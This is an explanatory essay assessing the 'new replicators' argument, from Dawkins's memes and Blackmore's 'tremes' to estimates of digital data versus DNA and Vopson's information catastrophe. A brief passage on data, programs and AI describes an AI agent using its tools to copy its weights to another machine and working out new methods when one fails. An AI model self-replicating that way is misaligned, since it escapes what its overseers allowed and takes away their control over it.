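# Big data and self-replicating software as a catastrophic risk: the "new replicators" argument

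## What is the "new replicators" argument?

The "new replicators" argument is the claim that digital information, which machines now copy and sort in enormous quantities, could start to evolve by natural selection. If it did, the information that spreads best would come to fill the world's computers, whether or not it still served the people who made it. The name comes from Richard Dawkins's popular book on evolution, *The Selfish Gene* (1976), whose eleventh chapter, "Memes: the new replicators", is about human culture. In 2013 a columnist applied the idea to "big data", and by 2026 researchers were disputing a version about evolvable AI, meaning AI systems that undergo selection as people or machines copy them with inherited differences. The most alarming version of the argument ends in a global catastrophe.

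### The basic terms

A replicator is anything that people, cells or machines copy and whose own features affect how often they copy it. A cake recipe is a replicator because cooks pass it on, and the quality of the cake affects how many do. In Edge's *This Is My Vision Of "Life"*, Dawkins similarly says that the first replicator on Earth, some four billion years ago, had the power to replicate, could influence its own probability of replicating, and made slight errors.

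Those errors matter because evolution needs three conditions, all of which the recipe can meet. Heredity means that copies resemble their source, as when a friend copies out the recipe and bakes nearly the same cake. Variation means that copies differ, as when one cook writes "two eggs" where the original had three. Selection means that some differences lead to more copies. If the two-egg cake tastes better, more guests ask for the recipe, and after some years most of the recipes in the neighbourhood call for two eggs. This can happen without anyone planning it, whether the recipe is on a card, on a website or in a molecule of DNA.

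A meme, in Dawkins's sense, is a unit of culture, such as a tune or an idea, that spreads by imitation. Most people learned "Happy Birthday", for example, by hearing others sing it. The captioned pictures now called memes are a small class of them. In *The meme's eye view*, the psychologist Susan Blackmore recommends keeping to the Oxford English Dictionary's definition, an element of culture passed on by non-genetic means, especially imitation. Memes plainly exist on that definition, because people imitate one another. To count as replicators, they must meet a stricter test and be able to sustain evolution.

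Viruses and worms are programs that copy themselves. A virus attaches to other files and spreads when people share them, as when an accountant emails an infected spreadsheet to a client. A worm spreads between machines on its own, so one infected laptop can infect the rest of an office overnight without anyone opening a file.

### What Dawkins claimed in 1976

Most of *The Selfish Gene* concerns genes and the bodies they build, which Dawkins calls their "survival machines". In chapter 11, he asks what would have to be true of life anywhere in the universe, even where the chemistry was quite different. He answers that "all life evolves by the differential survival of replicating entities". DNA happens to be the replicating entity that prevails on Earth. If the principle is general, anything else that meets the conditions should evolve too, and Dawkins proposes culture as an existing example.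 Tunes, catch-phrases, clothes fashions and ways of making pots spread from brain to brain by imitation, much as genes pass from body to body through sperm and egg.

Memes also compete, because a brain has limited memory and can attend to only a few things at once. Dawkins compares it to the computer centres of the 1970s, which rationed each user's computing time and storage. A meme that holds someone's attention does so at the expense of its rivals. It succeeds by being copied into other brains, which may have nothing to do with how many children its carriers have. Dawkins gives the example of celibacy. A gene that made its carriers celibate would soon vanish, but the idea that priests should be celibate can pass from older priests to boys for centuries.

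Dawkins then argues that DNA need not remain the only replicator. *Universal Darwinism and Human History* quotes his claim that whenever conditions allow a new kind of replicator to copy itself, the new replicators "will tend to take over, and start a new kind ...". Dawkins adds that this evolution will "in no necessary sense be subservient to the old".

The claim that a new replicator need not serve the old one follows fairly directly from the celibacy case. The claim that new replicators "take over" is weaker, because the phrase is much looser. Memes did not get rid of genes or people. On Dawkins's own account, culture began to change human life far faster than genetic evolution could. Reading "take over" as replacement or extinction requires an argument that the chapter does not contain. The chapter ends instead with Dawkins's claim that human beings have foresight and can "rebel against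 the tyranny of the selfish replicators".

Blackmore (2024), in *Gene and Meme*, explains that memes are "selfish" in the sense that they spread for their own benefit and not necessarily for that of their carriers. She says this separates memetics from theories that ultimately explain culture by biological advantage. "Benefit" is shorthand here, since a meme such as a tune has no wishes, and the tunes that survive are the ones that are good at spreading.

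Many scholars reject the claim even for culture. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould called memetics a "meaningless metaphor". Dan Sperber, who studies how ideas spread, argues that people reconstruct a story or custom in their own way rather than copy it, so there may be no stable thing for selection to act on. Dawkins partly anticipated this objection. He wrote in the chapter that a good replicator should be long-lived, prolific and accurately copied, and he conceded that memes seem weak on accuracy. Computer files largely avoid this problem because machines copy them bit for bit, which is one reason the argument looked more promising when it was applied to computers instead of brains.

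### From culture to "big data"

Dawkins made that move first, in an endnote to the 1989 edition of *The Selfish Gene*, which Quotables' *selfish gene tidbits 5* (2018) reproduces. He calls it "obviously predictable" that electronic computers would come to host self-replicating patterns of information, and describes networks, electronic mail and shared floppy discs as a "perfect milieu" for them. He also admits that he was wrong in 1976 to think a harmful self-copying program unlikely. He had supposed that one would have to arise by accident, from an error in copying a legitimate program, but by 1989 malicious programmers were writing viruses and worms on purpose.

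"Big Data: The New Replicators", a column on the website Big Think, gave the data version of the argument its name. Dominic Basulto, a "digital thinker" at the New York firm Electric Artists and a contributor to a Washington Post blog on innovation, wrote it in late March or early April 2013. His list of pieces places it just before one on Beyoncé and Jay-Z's trip to Havana, which took place in the week of their April 4 anniversary, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beyonce, Jay-Z celebrate 5th anniversary in Havana, Cuba*.

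"Big data" was a fashionable phrase at the time. In *The Rise of Big Data*, an essay in Foreign Affairs that same spring, Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger estimated the world's stored information at about 1,200 exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). That was enough to give every living person 320 times as much information as historians think the Library of Alexandria held. The digital share of stored information had risen from a quarter in 2000 to more than 98% by 2013.

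Basulto applied Dawkins's principle about replicating entities to big data. In this analogy, computers are survival machines for data, just as bodies are survival machines built by genes, and data becomes a rival to human genes. The short opinion piece offers no evidence for it. The most dramatic claim, that data rivals genes, is also the weakest, because two things compete only if they need the same scarce resource. Memes compete with each other for attention, but genes need bodies, food and mates, while data needs storage and electricity. These needs overlap somewhat, but the argument requires evidence that the overlap is large enough to matter.

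Gapingvoid's marketing post *It was not you who ate the idea* reuses several of Basulto's sentences with small changes, including one suggesting that data might be "actively looking for ways to propagate themselves". Taken literally, this is false because data do not look for anything, but Darwinian evolution does not require them to.

The post is more useful as an example of copied digital text. Dawkins wrote of "a new kind of evolution", but Basulto's column leaves out the word "new", and so does the post. Somebody copied the text with alterations, and the copying error passed to the next generation, which shows heredity and variation. There is no sign that dropping the word made the sentence spread faster, so the example does not show selection, and in any case a person did the copying.

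### The argument as five premises

Neither Dawkins nor Basulto sets the reasoning out step by step. Spelled out, it needs five premises:

1. Machines copy digital information on a vast scale.
2. The copies vary, and they pass on their differences when something copies them in turn.
3. Machines, rather than people, increasingly decide what to copy.
4. What spreads is then whatever spreads best, useful to people or not.
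5. This could do harm on a global scale and be hard to stop.

The vast scale of the copying is undisputed, but by itself it proves very little. A government can print fifty million identical tax forms without the forms evolving. Evolution begins only if copies differ and later copies inherit the differences, so citing the growth of data as evidence for the argument skips premise 2.

Premise 3 separates the argument from ordinary memetics. In Dawkins's chapter, human brains copy and select memes, so a meme must at least appeal to somebody. Software that ranks posts in a feed, or selects which files to cache on which server, removes some of that constraint. In the National Humanities Center's *Temes* (2010), Blackmore proposes that information that machines copy, vary and select without people is a third replicator, after genes and memes. How much people are still involved is an empirical question,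 and the answer differs between systems. With ranking software, for example, an engineer usually chose the ranking criteria.

Without its last few words, the fourth premise would be a tautology, since whatever spreads best will spread. The premise matters only where what spreads best differs from what is useful to people. If a search engine promotes pages because readers find them helpful, the pages that spread best are roughly the helpful ones, and selection benefits people. Junk email, by contrast, persists even though nearly everyone who receives it would rather not, because sending it costs almost nothing and a few recipients reply.

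The last premise is a larger step than any of the others, because most replicators are harmless or merely annoying. To cause a catastrophe, a replicator must be able to do serious damage and must also spread faster than people can remove it. The usual support for the second requirement is the arithmetic of doubling, by which one copy becomes more than a billion after thirty doublings. Dawkins's *The Replication Bomb* compares the arrival of self-replicating yet variable entities to the trigger of an explosion, in which some quantity passes a critical value and then escalates out of control. But explosions run out of fuel, and a population of programs grows only while each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before somebody deletes it. The arithmetic shows how fast programs could multiply under good conditions, but it is not evidence that conditions will be good.

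### Data, programs and AI systems

Much of the argument's apparent strength comes from conflating passive data, self-copying programs, and AI systems that can copy themselves. Evidence about one is not necessarily evidence about another. Figures on storage growth concern data, and stories of computer epidemics concern programs, while recent fears are mostly about AI.

Passive data, such as photographs, payroll records, songs and web pages, contains no instructions for copying itself, so a person or another program has to copy it. Some passive data still fits the definition of a replicator, such as a funny photograph that people share because it is funny. A payroll record that backup software copies every night does not fit, because the software copies every file on the disk regardless of its contents. Most of the world's data may be closer to the payroll record than to the photograph. A chain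 letter is close to the next category because it contains the instruction "copy this and send it on", but a reader still has to carry out the instruction.

A computer copies a self-copying program by following the program's own instructions. The idea is about as old as the electronic computer. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, the first rigorous theory and the first working examples date from the 1940s and especially the 1950s. Self-copying was easier in software than in hardware from the start, because a program does not have to build a physical duplicate out of parts. Viruses and worms are the best-known descendants of these early programs, and they have done real damage. But a program that copies itself perfectly does not evolve, however far it spreads. A programmer may simply have written the new versions that appear from time to time.

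AI systems belong partly to each of the other two categories. The core of a modern AI model is its weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces. Stored on a disk, the weights are passive data. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, but in that case people make the copies. A model can also run as an agent, meaning an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. An agent with the right access could use those tools to set up a working copy of itself, including its weights and supporting software, on another machine. This is AI self-replication. An important difference from a conventional worm is that the worm's author decides in advance how it will get into new machines, whereas an agent that fails with one method can try to work out another. A worm can also be tiny and run on almost any computer, while the weights of a capable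 model take up many gigabytes and need expensive chips to run at a useful speed.

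## Why would digital information count as a new replicator?

Two versions of the argument are much more developed than the one in Basulto's column, which only compared data with genes. Susan Blackmore has argued since 2008 that machines are taking over the copying, varying and selecting of information, which would make digital information a replicator in its own right. In *Information in the Biosphere* (2016), the biologists Gillings and Kemp and the communication scholar Hilbert compare the amount of data on the world's disks with the amount of DNA in its living cells, and conclude that a major change in evolution is already under way.

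### Blackmore's third replicator

For years Blackmore used the word "meme" for anything that people copy, including websites and gadgets. In *The Third Replicator* (2009), a New Scientist article, she explains that she saw no principled way to separate these from songs and gestures, and thought a false distinction worse than none. She changed her mind after asking what had separated memes from genes, and concluded that both the information and the machinery were new. Genes are stretches of DNA that cells copy. Memes are behaviours that brains copy, vary (a singer changes a line) and select (a listener remembers one song and forgets nine). By the same reasoning, digital information becomes a third replicator once computers do the copying, varying and selecting themselves.

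In the TED talk *Memes and "temes"*, Blackmore (2008) named this information "temes", short for technological memes. People kept misspelling the word, and Wired printed it as "team". According to Blackmore's *Genes, memes, and temes/tremes*, she switched to "tremes" in 2014.

On her account, each new replicator is first copied using the previous one's equipment. Genes build bodies, and one kind of body, an ape, began to imitate its companions and so became copying equipment for memes. Its descendants built presses, phones and computers to store and spread their memes, and the computers are now becoming copying equipment for tremes.

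Most technology does only some of the copying, varying and selecting of information. A printing press copies, but authors still write the variations and readers still choose among them, as Blackmore points out in *Artificial, Self-Replicating Meme Machines* (2009). Search engines impressed her because software does much of the selecting. Google copies pages, selects from them and combines the selection in a new way, so she counts it as doing all three. The results may then go to another program without anyone reading them.

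But a system can copy, vary and select information without forming a cycle. For selection to produce cumulative change, the winning variants must be the ones that machines copy next. Tomorrow's list of Google results for "cheap flights" is not copied from today's, because the software builds each list afresh from its index, though past searches and links do affect later rankings. Blackmore (2010), in *Dangerous Memes; or, What the Pandorans let loose*, a chapter in a NASA book, partly concedes this problem when she remarks that "books don't carry around their own printing presses", whereas organisms carry their copying machinery inside them.

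Blackmore's confidence has changed more than her evidence has. In 2008 she told the TED audience that machines were "nearly there". In 2010 she guessed that the information machines handle entirely by themselves was "tiny but growing", and agreed that nearly everything on the internet was still ordinary memes. Blackmore (2014), in *Memes, tremes and the future of consciousness*, says she does not know whether any such information exists yet. In a Guardian article dated September 2015 in her list of publications, *Tremes*, and reproduced in Adom Online's *It's too late to give machines ethics*, she writes that tremes are "already evolving way beyond our control", though her main example is still Google.

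### Why she thinks a new replicator endangers a planet

Blackmore calls humans the "Pandoran species", after the woman in Greek myth who opened the box of evils. She writes that getting a new replicator is "always dangerous for any planet", because evolution has no foresight. A replicator spreads wherever conditions allow, whatever this does to its hosts, and the hosts realize what they have started only when it is well under way. She compares the process to a parasite entering a new host species. The parasite may kill the host and die with it, or the two may adapt until each depends on the other.

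Blackmore's main example is memes. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, and its size makes childbirth painful and sometimes fatal. Blackmore thinks memes caused the brain to grow this large. In her account, once people began imitating one another, those who copied the most successful memes left more children, so genes for large, imitative brains spread. She calls this "memetic drive". She says it could have driven our ancestors extinct, but they survived, and language and the rest of culture turned from parasites into partners.

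The danger from tremes comes from their use of resources. People keep building computers because they like what computers give them, and those computers need energy and materials. In 2009 Blackmore suggested blaming climate change on this new evolutionary process instead of on ourselves. For now, tremes would not survive our extinction, because people run the power stations and repair the machines. Blackmore expects that to change if machines learn to build and repair themselves, since they could then keep running in a climate that no human could tolerate.

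Her NASA chapter lists six possible outcomes, without estimating how likely each one is. In the worst, the third replicator destroys all life and itself. In a second, only humanity dies, and in a third, the machines outlive everything else. The two milder outcomes are stable coexistence and a merger of people with their machines. The last is a fourth replicator, which she imagines as civilisations copying themselves from planet to planet.

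She also uses the idea to explain why nobody has heard from aliens. In 1961 the astronomer Frank Drake proposed an equation for the number of civilisations in our galaxy able to communicate with us. Blackmore's replacement is:

N = n × fR1 × fR2 × fR3 × L

Here n is the number of planets in the galaxy, and fR1 is the fraction of them on which a first replicator survives. The next two terms are the fraction of those planets on which a second replicator survives, and the fraction of those on which a third does. L is the fraction of a planet's life for which the third replicator persists. If every new replicator is likely to be fatal, N is small and we should expect few signals from other planets. Blackmore admits that nobody knows enough to estimate most of the fractions, so the equation restates her claim without supporting it.

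One planet's history is limited evidence that new replicators are "always dangerous". Life survived the first replicator and people survived the second, but this is weak reassurance, since nobody would be around to discuss it if they hadn't. The bigger problem is that the argument for the danger of memes depends on memetic drive. Most biologists, as Blackmore acknowledges, think culture and language evolved because they helped people survive and reproduce. If they are right, difficult births were a side effect of changes that benefited the same genes overall, and not evidence that a second replicator endangered humans.

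One part of the parasite comparison applies well to software. Blackmore cites evidence that diseases tend to be more harmful when they spread between unrelated hosts than when parents pass them to children, because a parasite that spreads through its host's children needs the host to live long enough to have them. A program that spreads from machine to machine doesn't need the last machine to keep working.

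Some critics objected to Blackmore's wording. Neuroanthropology's *We hate memes, pass it on…* (2008) complained that she gives ideas a personality, with drives and desires, and mocked her for saying "Don't think we created the Internet". That quotation is unfair because it leaves out the end of her sentence. According to the transcript, and to Zuckerman's account from the conference, *ted2008 memes and temes* (2008), she told the audience not to think that we created the internet *for our own benefit*. She was disputing who benefits from it and never denied that people built it. She also explained that "trying" to spread was shorthand for spreading wherever possible. But she also said that people will think they are choosing brain implants and drugs that keep them awake when really "the temes are making us do it". This is a causal claim, and she offers no way to distinguish it from people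 simply wanting the implants.

### The 2010 forum

In August 2010 the New York Times republished Blackmore's article, and she defended a longer version in an online forum at the National Humanities Center. Hans-Cees Speel asked what was new. He argued that laws, churches and governments also outgrow any one person's understanding and produce results that nobody wanted. People keep them because they are useful, and sometimes they go badly wrong. He asked why a computer network should need a third layer of evolution if a government does not.

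Blackmore replied that she had puzzled over this question for years. She considered institutions memes because people still do the varying and selecting in them. In her view, tremes begin only where machines do both, and she saw the beginnings of this in search engines, software-generated spam websites, and worms abandoned by their creators. This distinction is reasonable, but very little qualifies as a treme under it, and the family photographs, films and newspapers that fill so many disks do not.

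Ilya Nosyrev asked why books and stone tools should not count as well. A Stone Age toolmaker could copy an axe by looking at it and chipping another stone, and over many generations the axes improved. He suggested that an extraterrestrial archaeologist might mistake the axes for the fossils of some animal. Blackmore answered that an axe cannot copy, vary or select anything, and that the new step comes when a human product can do these things itself.

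Nosyrev also supplied a better example than her own. Some web pages reach the top of search results because their structure happens to suit the ranking software, even when the text is junk. A feature of the page affects how widely it spreads, and software selects which pages do. The example is still incomplete, because someone usually has to notice that the structure works before more pages use it.

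Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, wanted a definition of "teme". He argued that culture existed long before Dawkins named its units, but no comparable machine phenomenon yet existed for "teme" to describe. Most of the internet, he said, was newspapers, gossip and music in digital form. Blackmore offered him two definitions, which she repeated in her closing reply in the National Humanities Center's *Comments on* (2010). A teme is either "information copied, varied and selected by machine" or the replicator involved when machines copy, vary and select *digital* information.

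The choice of definition matters for Winfield's own laboratory, where small robots imitated each other's movements imperfectly and selected which ones to repeat. Those movements are tremes under the first definition but not under the second, which covers only digital information. Blackmore asked Winfield which definition he preferred. She also asked whether any expert could find out how much of the world's storage held information of this sort. That question is important because without an answer nobody can say whether what she defined is common, rare or absent.

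Steven Novella, a neurologist, had raised a different difficulty in The NESS's *Memes and the Singularity* (2009). He thought Blackmore's idea had merit, but argued that without humans "the cycle of information is not really complete", because people give the information its context and use. He also doubted that anyone could identify the moment when machines became independent. If people merge with their technology, as some futurists expect, human brains may always remain part of the cycle.

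He is right about most present systems, but having a person in the loop does not prevent evolution. Farmers complete the loop for wheat by choosing which grain to sow, and their choices have changed wheat enormously. But farmers control the direction of that change, as people do when they select digital information.

### Counting bytes against DNA

Gillings and colleagues place digital information in a series of "major transitions", rare changes in how life stores and passes on information or in what counts as an individual. In earlier transitions, DNA took over from RNA, single cells joined into bodies, and people began using language to pass on what they had learned. Gillings and colleagues argue that the joining of biological and digital information could be as important as any of these.

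They estimate that the world's digital storage was about 5 zettabytes in 2014 (a zettabyte is 10²¹ bytes). Such figures are rough, and this one is four times what Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger had estimated only a year earlier. For comparison, they start from an estimate that all the cells on Earth contain 5.3 × 10³⁷ base pairs of DNA. At four base pairs per byte, that is about 1.3 × 10³⁷ bytes.

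"Information in the Biosphere: Biological and Digital Worlds" claims in its abstract that digital information has reached "a similar magnitude" to the information in the biosphere. But by the paper's own figures, DNA holds about 2.6 quadrillion times as much information as digital storage. The world's digital storage did hold about 500 times as much as the individual genomes of all living people, which would take up about 10¹⁹ bytes.

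They forecast that digital storage will catch up with DNA in about 110 years. Anyone can check this with one formula, where g is the yearly growth rate:

years = ln(2.65 × 10¹⁵) / ln(1 + g)

At 38% annual growth, digital storage would take 110 years to double another 51 times. But the paper gives the current growth rate as 30–38%, and at 30% it would take 135 years. The paper also says that storage has doubled about every two and a half years, which works out at 32% growth and 128 years. Even a fourfold error in today's total would shift the date by only about five years. The estimate depends far more on whether storage can keep doubling that many times, and it doubled about 12 times in the three decades the paper describes.

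The volume of data is a poor guide to how much replication is happening. Security cameras in car parks add a great deal to the world's data without any of their recordings being copied, while a self-copying program of 500 bytes could be on a million computers and take up only half a gigabyte in total.

Measures of biological information have the same problem. The largest animal genome that Gillings and colleagues mention is about twenty times the size they give for the human genome, but that doesn't make the animal twenty times as evolved. The total for all DNA also counts the same genome again in every cell of a body, so it is a reasonable measure of how many copies exist but a poor one of how much different information life contains.

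### What is the unit, and does it vary?

Gillings and colleagues name a unit of replication for each stage in their series, and for digital information they choose the bit, a single 0 or 1. This cannot be right if a replicator's own features have to affect how often it spreads, because every 1 is the same as every other 1. When someone forwards a joke, the computer copies thousands of bits only because they belong to the joke. The unit that people or machines select must be something larger, such as the joke, a passage of text, a program or a whole file. Gillings and colleagues' own examples of selection involve units of this size. Some tweets spread while others remain a single copy, and a video becomes more abundant each time somebody downloads it.

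Their argument about accuracy is stronger. They give an error rate of between one in 100 million and one in 10 billion for each letter of DNA copied, and between one in a million and one in 10¹⁷ for digital copying. A digital error rate of one in a million is worse than DNA's, but engineers can choose where in that range a system falls, because Claude Shannon proved that suitable coding can make errors on a noisy channel as rare as anyone likes.

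Accurate copying preserves heredity but limits variation. At the lowest error rate, a computer copying a five-megabyte song (40 million bits) would get one bit wrong in about 2.5 billion copies. A bacterium with five million base pairs, copying at DNA's best rate, makes a mistake about once in every 2,000 divisions. Gillings and colleagues suggest that the speed of digital copying may compensate for its lower error rate. But a wrong bit in a song causes at most a click, and Naomi Most, who defended Blackmore in the forum, observed that a program with errors "will simply not run".

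Gillings and colleagues attribute useful variation in digital information to deliberate changes and new combinations, not copying errors. Wikipedia had received 750 million edits by the time they wrote, most of them directed rather than random. Software also recombines old material, for instance to compose music in the style of Mozart. They call this "Lamarckian", after the biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that organisms pass on improvements they acquire during life. It produces novelty much faster than copying errors do, but for Wikipedia, at least, human editors are central to the process.

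### Competition or merger?

Gillings and colleagues think biological and digital information could end up either competing through natural selection or merging into a "superorganism" in which each performs the functions it is better suited to.

Their case for competition is weak. They say that digital replicators "do not compete for resources in quite the same way" as living things and "simply compete for reproduction", so the objection to Basulto's rivalry between data and genes applies here too. Their explanation of how digital replicators could harm people relies on AI systems that make consequential decisions at odds with human values. That is a serious worry, but it would be just as serious if digital information had never evolved.

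As evidence of merger, they point to how much people already depend on machines. Deaf children receive cochlear implants, drivers trust anti-lock brakes, and one in three American marriages, they report, begins online. But "symbiosis" is mostly a name for heavy use until people and programs reproduce together, as our cells and their mitochondria do. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria. They now reproduce only along with the cell that contains them, so whatever is good for the cell's descendants is generally good for theirs. Nothing similar links a dating website to the children of couples who met on it. The children do not inherit the software, and the company can rewrite it or shut it down without affecting them.

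### Vopson's "information catastrophe"

The physicist Melvin Vopson projected the growth of digital data in *The information catastrophe* (2020) without mentioning replicators. He took an IBM estimate that the world produces 2.5 × 10¹⁸ bytes of data a day, or about 7.3 × 10²¹ bits a year, and assumed that annual production would grow by 20% every year. After about 350 years, humanity would have produced more bits than there are atoms on Earth, roughly 10⁵⁰.

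Vopson then calculates the minimum energy needed to create this data. Landauer's principle sets a minimum amount of heat that erasing one bit must release, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Vopson applies the same minimum to creating a bit, although Gillings and colleagues take the principle to cover only deletion. Even on Vopson's reading, the minimum for all the data now created in a year is about 21 joules, enough to lift an apple some twenty metres. With 20% annual growth, he finds that it would overtake humanity's entire present power use in about 285 years. However, the paper mistakenly converts 18.5 terawatts to 18.5 × 10¹⁵ watts instead of 18.5 × 10¹² watts. Correcting this shortens the estimate to about 245 years.

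Vopson claims that half the planet's mass could eventually consist of digital information. This would take about 500 years at 20% annual growth, or until 2245 at 50%, the date in the Live Science headline *Half the atoms in the planet could be digital data by 2245*. The claim depends on his proposal that a stored bit has mass, which he says no experiment has yet confirmed.

The predicted catastrophe depends entirely on the assumed growth rates. Vopson told Live Science that he considers his rates somewhat conservative, but they cannot last, because in his paper's projections power runs out about a century before the bits outnumber the atoms. He concludes that power will limit data production. He also accepts that growth may level off once population growth slows and most people are online. The catastrophe would therefore never arrive, because nobody could produce the data it requires.

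*The Information Catastrophe and Space Settlement* (Cirkovic, 2022) treats the danger as a further reason to settle space, where civilisation would have more material and could run its computers colder, lowering the Landauer minimum. But at 20% annual growth, doubling the available power would meet demand for less than four more years, and multiplying it by a thousand would meet it for 38. No supply can keep up with such growth for long, which is a good reason not to expect it to continue.

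### Who is using the electricity?

In practice the limits arrive much sooner, because real computers use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. Blackmore wrote in 2009 that the web was using over 5% of the world's power. Gillings and colleagues wrote that data centres' share of global electricity use had risen from 1% to almost 3% in a decade, citing a 2011 report on the years 2005 to 2010. The 3% figure looks too high. The International Energy Agency, in its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected about 945 terawatt-hours for 2030. Blackmore's figure may have included home computers and networks, so it is not directly comparable.

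Using 415 terawatt-hours a year means drawing about 47 gigawatts on average. If that grew by 20% a year with no gains in efficiency, it would equal humanity's current total power use in about 33 years. The people paying for it would run short of money, power stations or reasons to keep expanding long before then.

The payments are also the obvious explanation for the growth so far. Companies build data centres because customers buy storage, video, advertising and AI services. Blackmore could reply that this is how tremes would spread, by being attractive to buyers, and wheat does spread because people want bread. But if every purchase counts as a success for tremes, no electricity figure could be evidence against the treme hypothesis.

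Her 2014 lecture offers a more useful idea, that if some information were evolving entirely without people, we would know about it only from its use of energy and computing resources. Worldwide totals can't reveal this use because they also include ordinary activity such as email. A cloud company's records are more promising because it bills customers for the storage and processing they use. An investigator could search those records for activity that no customer ordered and no engineer can explain, then check whether the files responsible were multiplying.

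## Does stored data evolve by natural selection?

Unexplained files multiplying on a cloud company's disks would not necessarily be evolving. They would be evolving only if the copies differed in ways that later copies inherited (the argument's second premise) and machines selected among them (the third). Both premises can be tested on passive data.

### Lewontin's conditions

The usual test comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, describes Lewontin's summary of natural selection as perhaps the most commonly cited. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, requires variation, selection and heredity, where heredity means that parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. For a file, this means that a version people copy often must give rise to versions that people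 also copy often.

Lewontin's conditions don't specify a mechanism of inheritance, and he says that cultural inheritance would do. They don't require scarcity either. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster still becomes a larger share of the population. So data could evolve without competing with genes, or even with other data, for anything in short supply.

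A thing doesn't have to copy itself to evolve by natural selection, so stored data isn't ruled out just because software copies it. Lewontin describes experiments in which Spiegelman and his colleagues put a single RNA molecule into a solution with chemical building blocks and an enzyme that copies RNA. The enzyme made occasional mistakes, and the mutants it copied fastest took over. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1, but without it both doubled every minute. The RNA supplied only the sequence and the enzyme did the copying, which is roughly how a photograph on a server relates to the server's software.

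### How to measure selection

The Price equation, named after George Price, turns these conditions into arithmetic. Its selection term gives the change in a variant's share of the population over one round of copying:

change in share = Cov(w, p) / mean w

Here w is the number of copies an item leaves, and p is 1 for items of the chosen variant and 0 for all others. The covariance Cov(w, p) is positive if items of that variant leave more copies than average, and negative if they leave fewer.

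Suppose an article circulates under two headlines, each on half the copies. In every round, each copy with the first headline leaves 1.0 copies and each copy with the second leaves 1.2, so the mean in the first round is 1.1. If w is the number of copies an item leaves, and p is 1 for the second headline and 0 for the first, their covariance is the average of w × p, which is 0.6, minus the product of their averages, 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55, or 0.05. Dividing by 1.1 shows that the second headline's share rises by about 4.5 percentage points, to 54.5% after one round. After ten rounds, it is about 86%.

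Now suppose a backup system copies both versions every night. Each leaves the same number of copies, so the covariance is zero and the shares stay at 50% however long the system runs. The equation does not include the total amount of data, which Gillings and colleagues compared with the world's DNA.

The full equation has a second term, for changes that happen during copying. Suppose a website shortens one in ten copies of the better headline, giving them the other headline's wording. The better headline then falls to 49.1% after the first round and eventually settles at 40%. If more than one copy in six changes this way, the copying errors outweigh the better headline's 20% advantage and it disappears.

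### Copying or rebuilding?

The two best-known objections to calling culture a replicator both centre on unfaithful copying. In *Dreams of memes and replicator machines* (2009), a reply to Blackmore's New Scientist article, the philosopher John Wilkins argues that culture contains almost no replicators. In his view, Dawkins based the definition of a replicator on the gene, which is a digital string with fixed positions where alternatives compete, and most of culture has nothing like that. One of Dawkins's examples was the fashion for wearing a baseball cap backwards, and Wilkins asks how many degrees a cap must be turned to count as backwards.

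Wilkins also recalls helping with a school project that produced a test tube of pure DNA. The DNA did not replicate, because DNA does nothing without a cell. It "just sat there in the tube", slowly breaking down. Wilkins thinks evolution needs "reproducers" rather than replicators. He takes the term from Jim Griesemer, and it refers to material things that produce offspring more like themselves than like anything else.

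The baseball cap example is a good objection to memes, but it applies poorly to computer files because a file has an exact sequence that software can check a copy against. The test tube example is a fair reason not to treat a file as an agent, but Spiegelman's RNA was also inert until somebody added an enzyme. Wilkins writes that if people make reproducers, those will evolve too, and he adds that every new species is a new kind of reproducer. By that count, Blackmore's third replicator is one among millions, which makes it much less dramatic.

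Dan Sperber's objection, that people mostly rebuild ideas instead of copying them, is harder to answer. In *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014) give the example of a lecturer who misspells a word on the board and a student who writes it correctly in her notes because she already knows the spelling. Similarly, a child can imitate the sound of the word "dog" but has to work out that it covers terriers and not cats.

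If people all tend to change an idea in the same direction when they rebuild it, their versions converge on what Claidière and colleagues call an attractor. Children settle on much the same central shade of red whichever samples adults show them, because human colour vision is much the same everywhere. They differ far more over "crimson". So a custom can stay stable for centuries without anyone copying it accurately. Sometimes one person's behaviour only triggers another's, as with contagious laughter, where the second person already knew how to laugh. In an earlier chapter, *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), Sperber warns that a chain of very similar items, each causing the next, may still not be inheritance.

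*More Memetic Misunderstandings*, a defence of memetics, replies that people's mental dispositions help make some memes more successful than others. That is true of some dispositions, and the Price equation shows which. A disposition to share funny headlines belongs in the selection term because it affects how many copies there are, while a disposition to correct spelling belongs in the second term because it changes the copy itself. Sperber argues that the second term is often large.

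Sperber's objection has little force for a forwarded photograph, because the second term is almost zero, but it is strong for anything that a person or a program rewrites along the way.

### Accurate copies and scarce variation

Selection uses up variation, and accurate copying does not replace it. After thirty rounds the better headline has 99.6% of the copies, so almost nothing remains to select, and evolution stops until somebody writes a third headline. Digital copying errors are too rare to produce one, and the routine changes that software makes provide little useful variation. For example, a website that recompresses a picture at every upload makes it a little blurrier each time.

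People make most of the useful changes to stored data, as they do with Wikipedia's edits, so the second premise holds for much of it only because people are involved. Software that writes new text could reduce this dependence on people.

Some researchers think evolution can happen without any copying. When Lewontin restated his three conditions in 1985, he called them "necessary as well as sufficient" (quoted in *Evolution and Natural Selection*), and one of them was that offspring resemble their parents. Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026) reply in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* with a computer model in which nothing has offspring.

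The model contains two types of unit, A and B, which the environment produces at random. Units can leave a lasting change in the environment that makes it produce more of their own type. At regular intervals the program wipes out every unit, leaving only these changes. In one run, the environment began by producing B twice as fast as A, but only A could alter it. With unlimited resources, A made up 83% of the population after two wipe-outs.

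Persistence mattered too, though less. When B lasted 20 time steps and A lasted 10, but they were otherwise identical, B dominated. Once A could alter the environment, it dominated despite its shorter life. On a grid of 100 linked environments, A started in one and had taken over nearly all of them after 35 wipe-outs.

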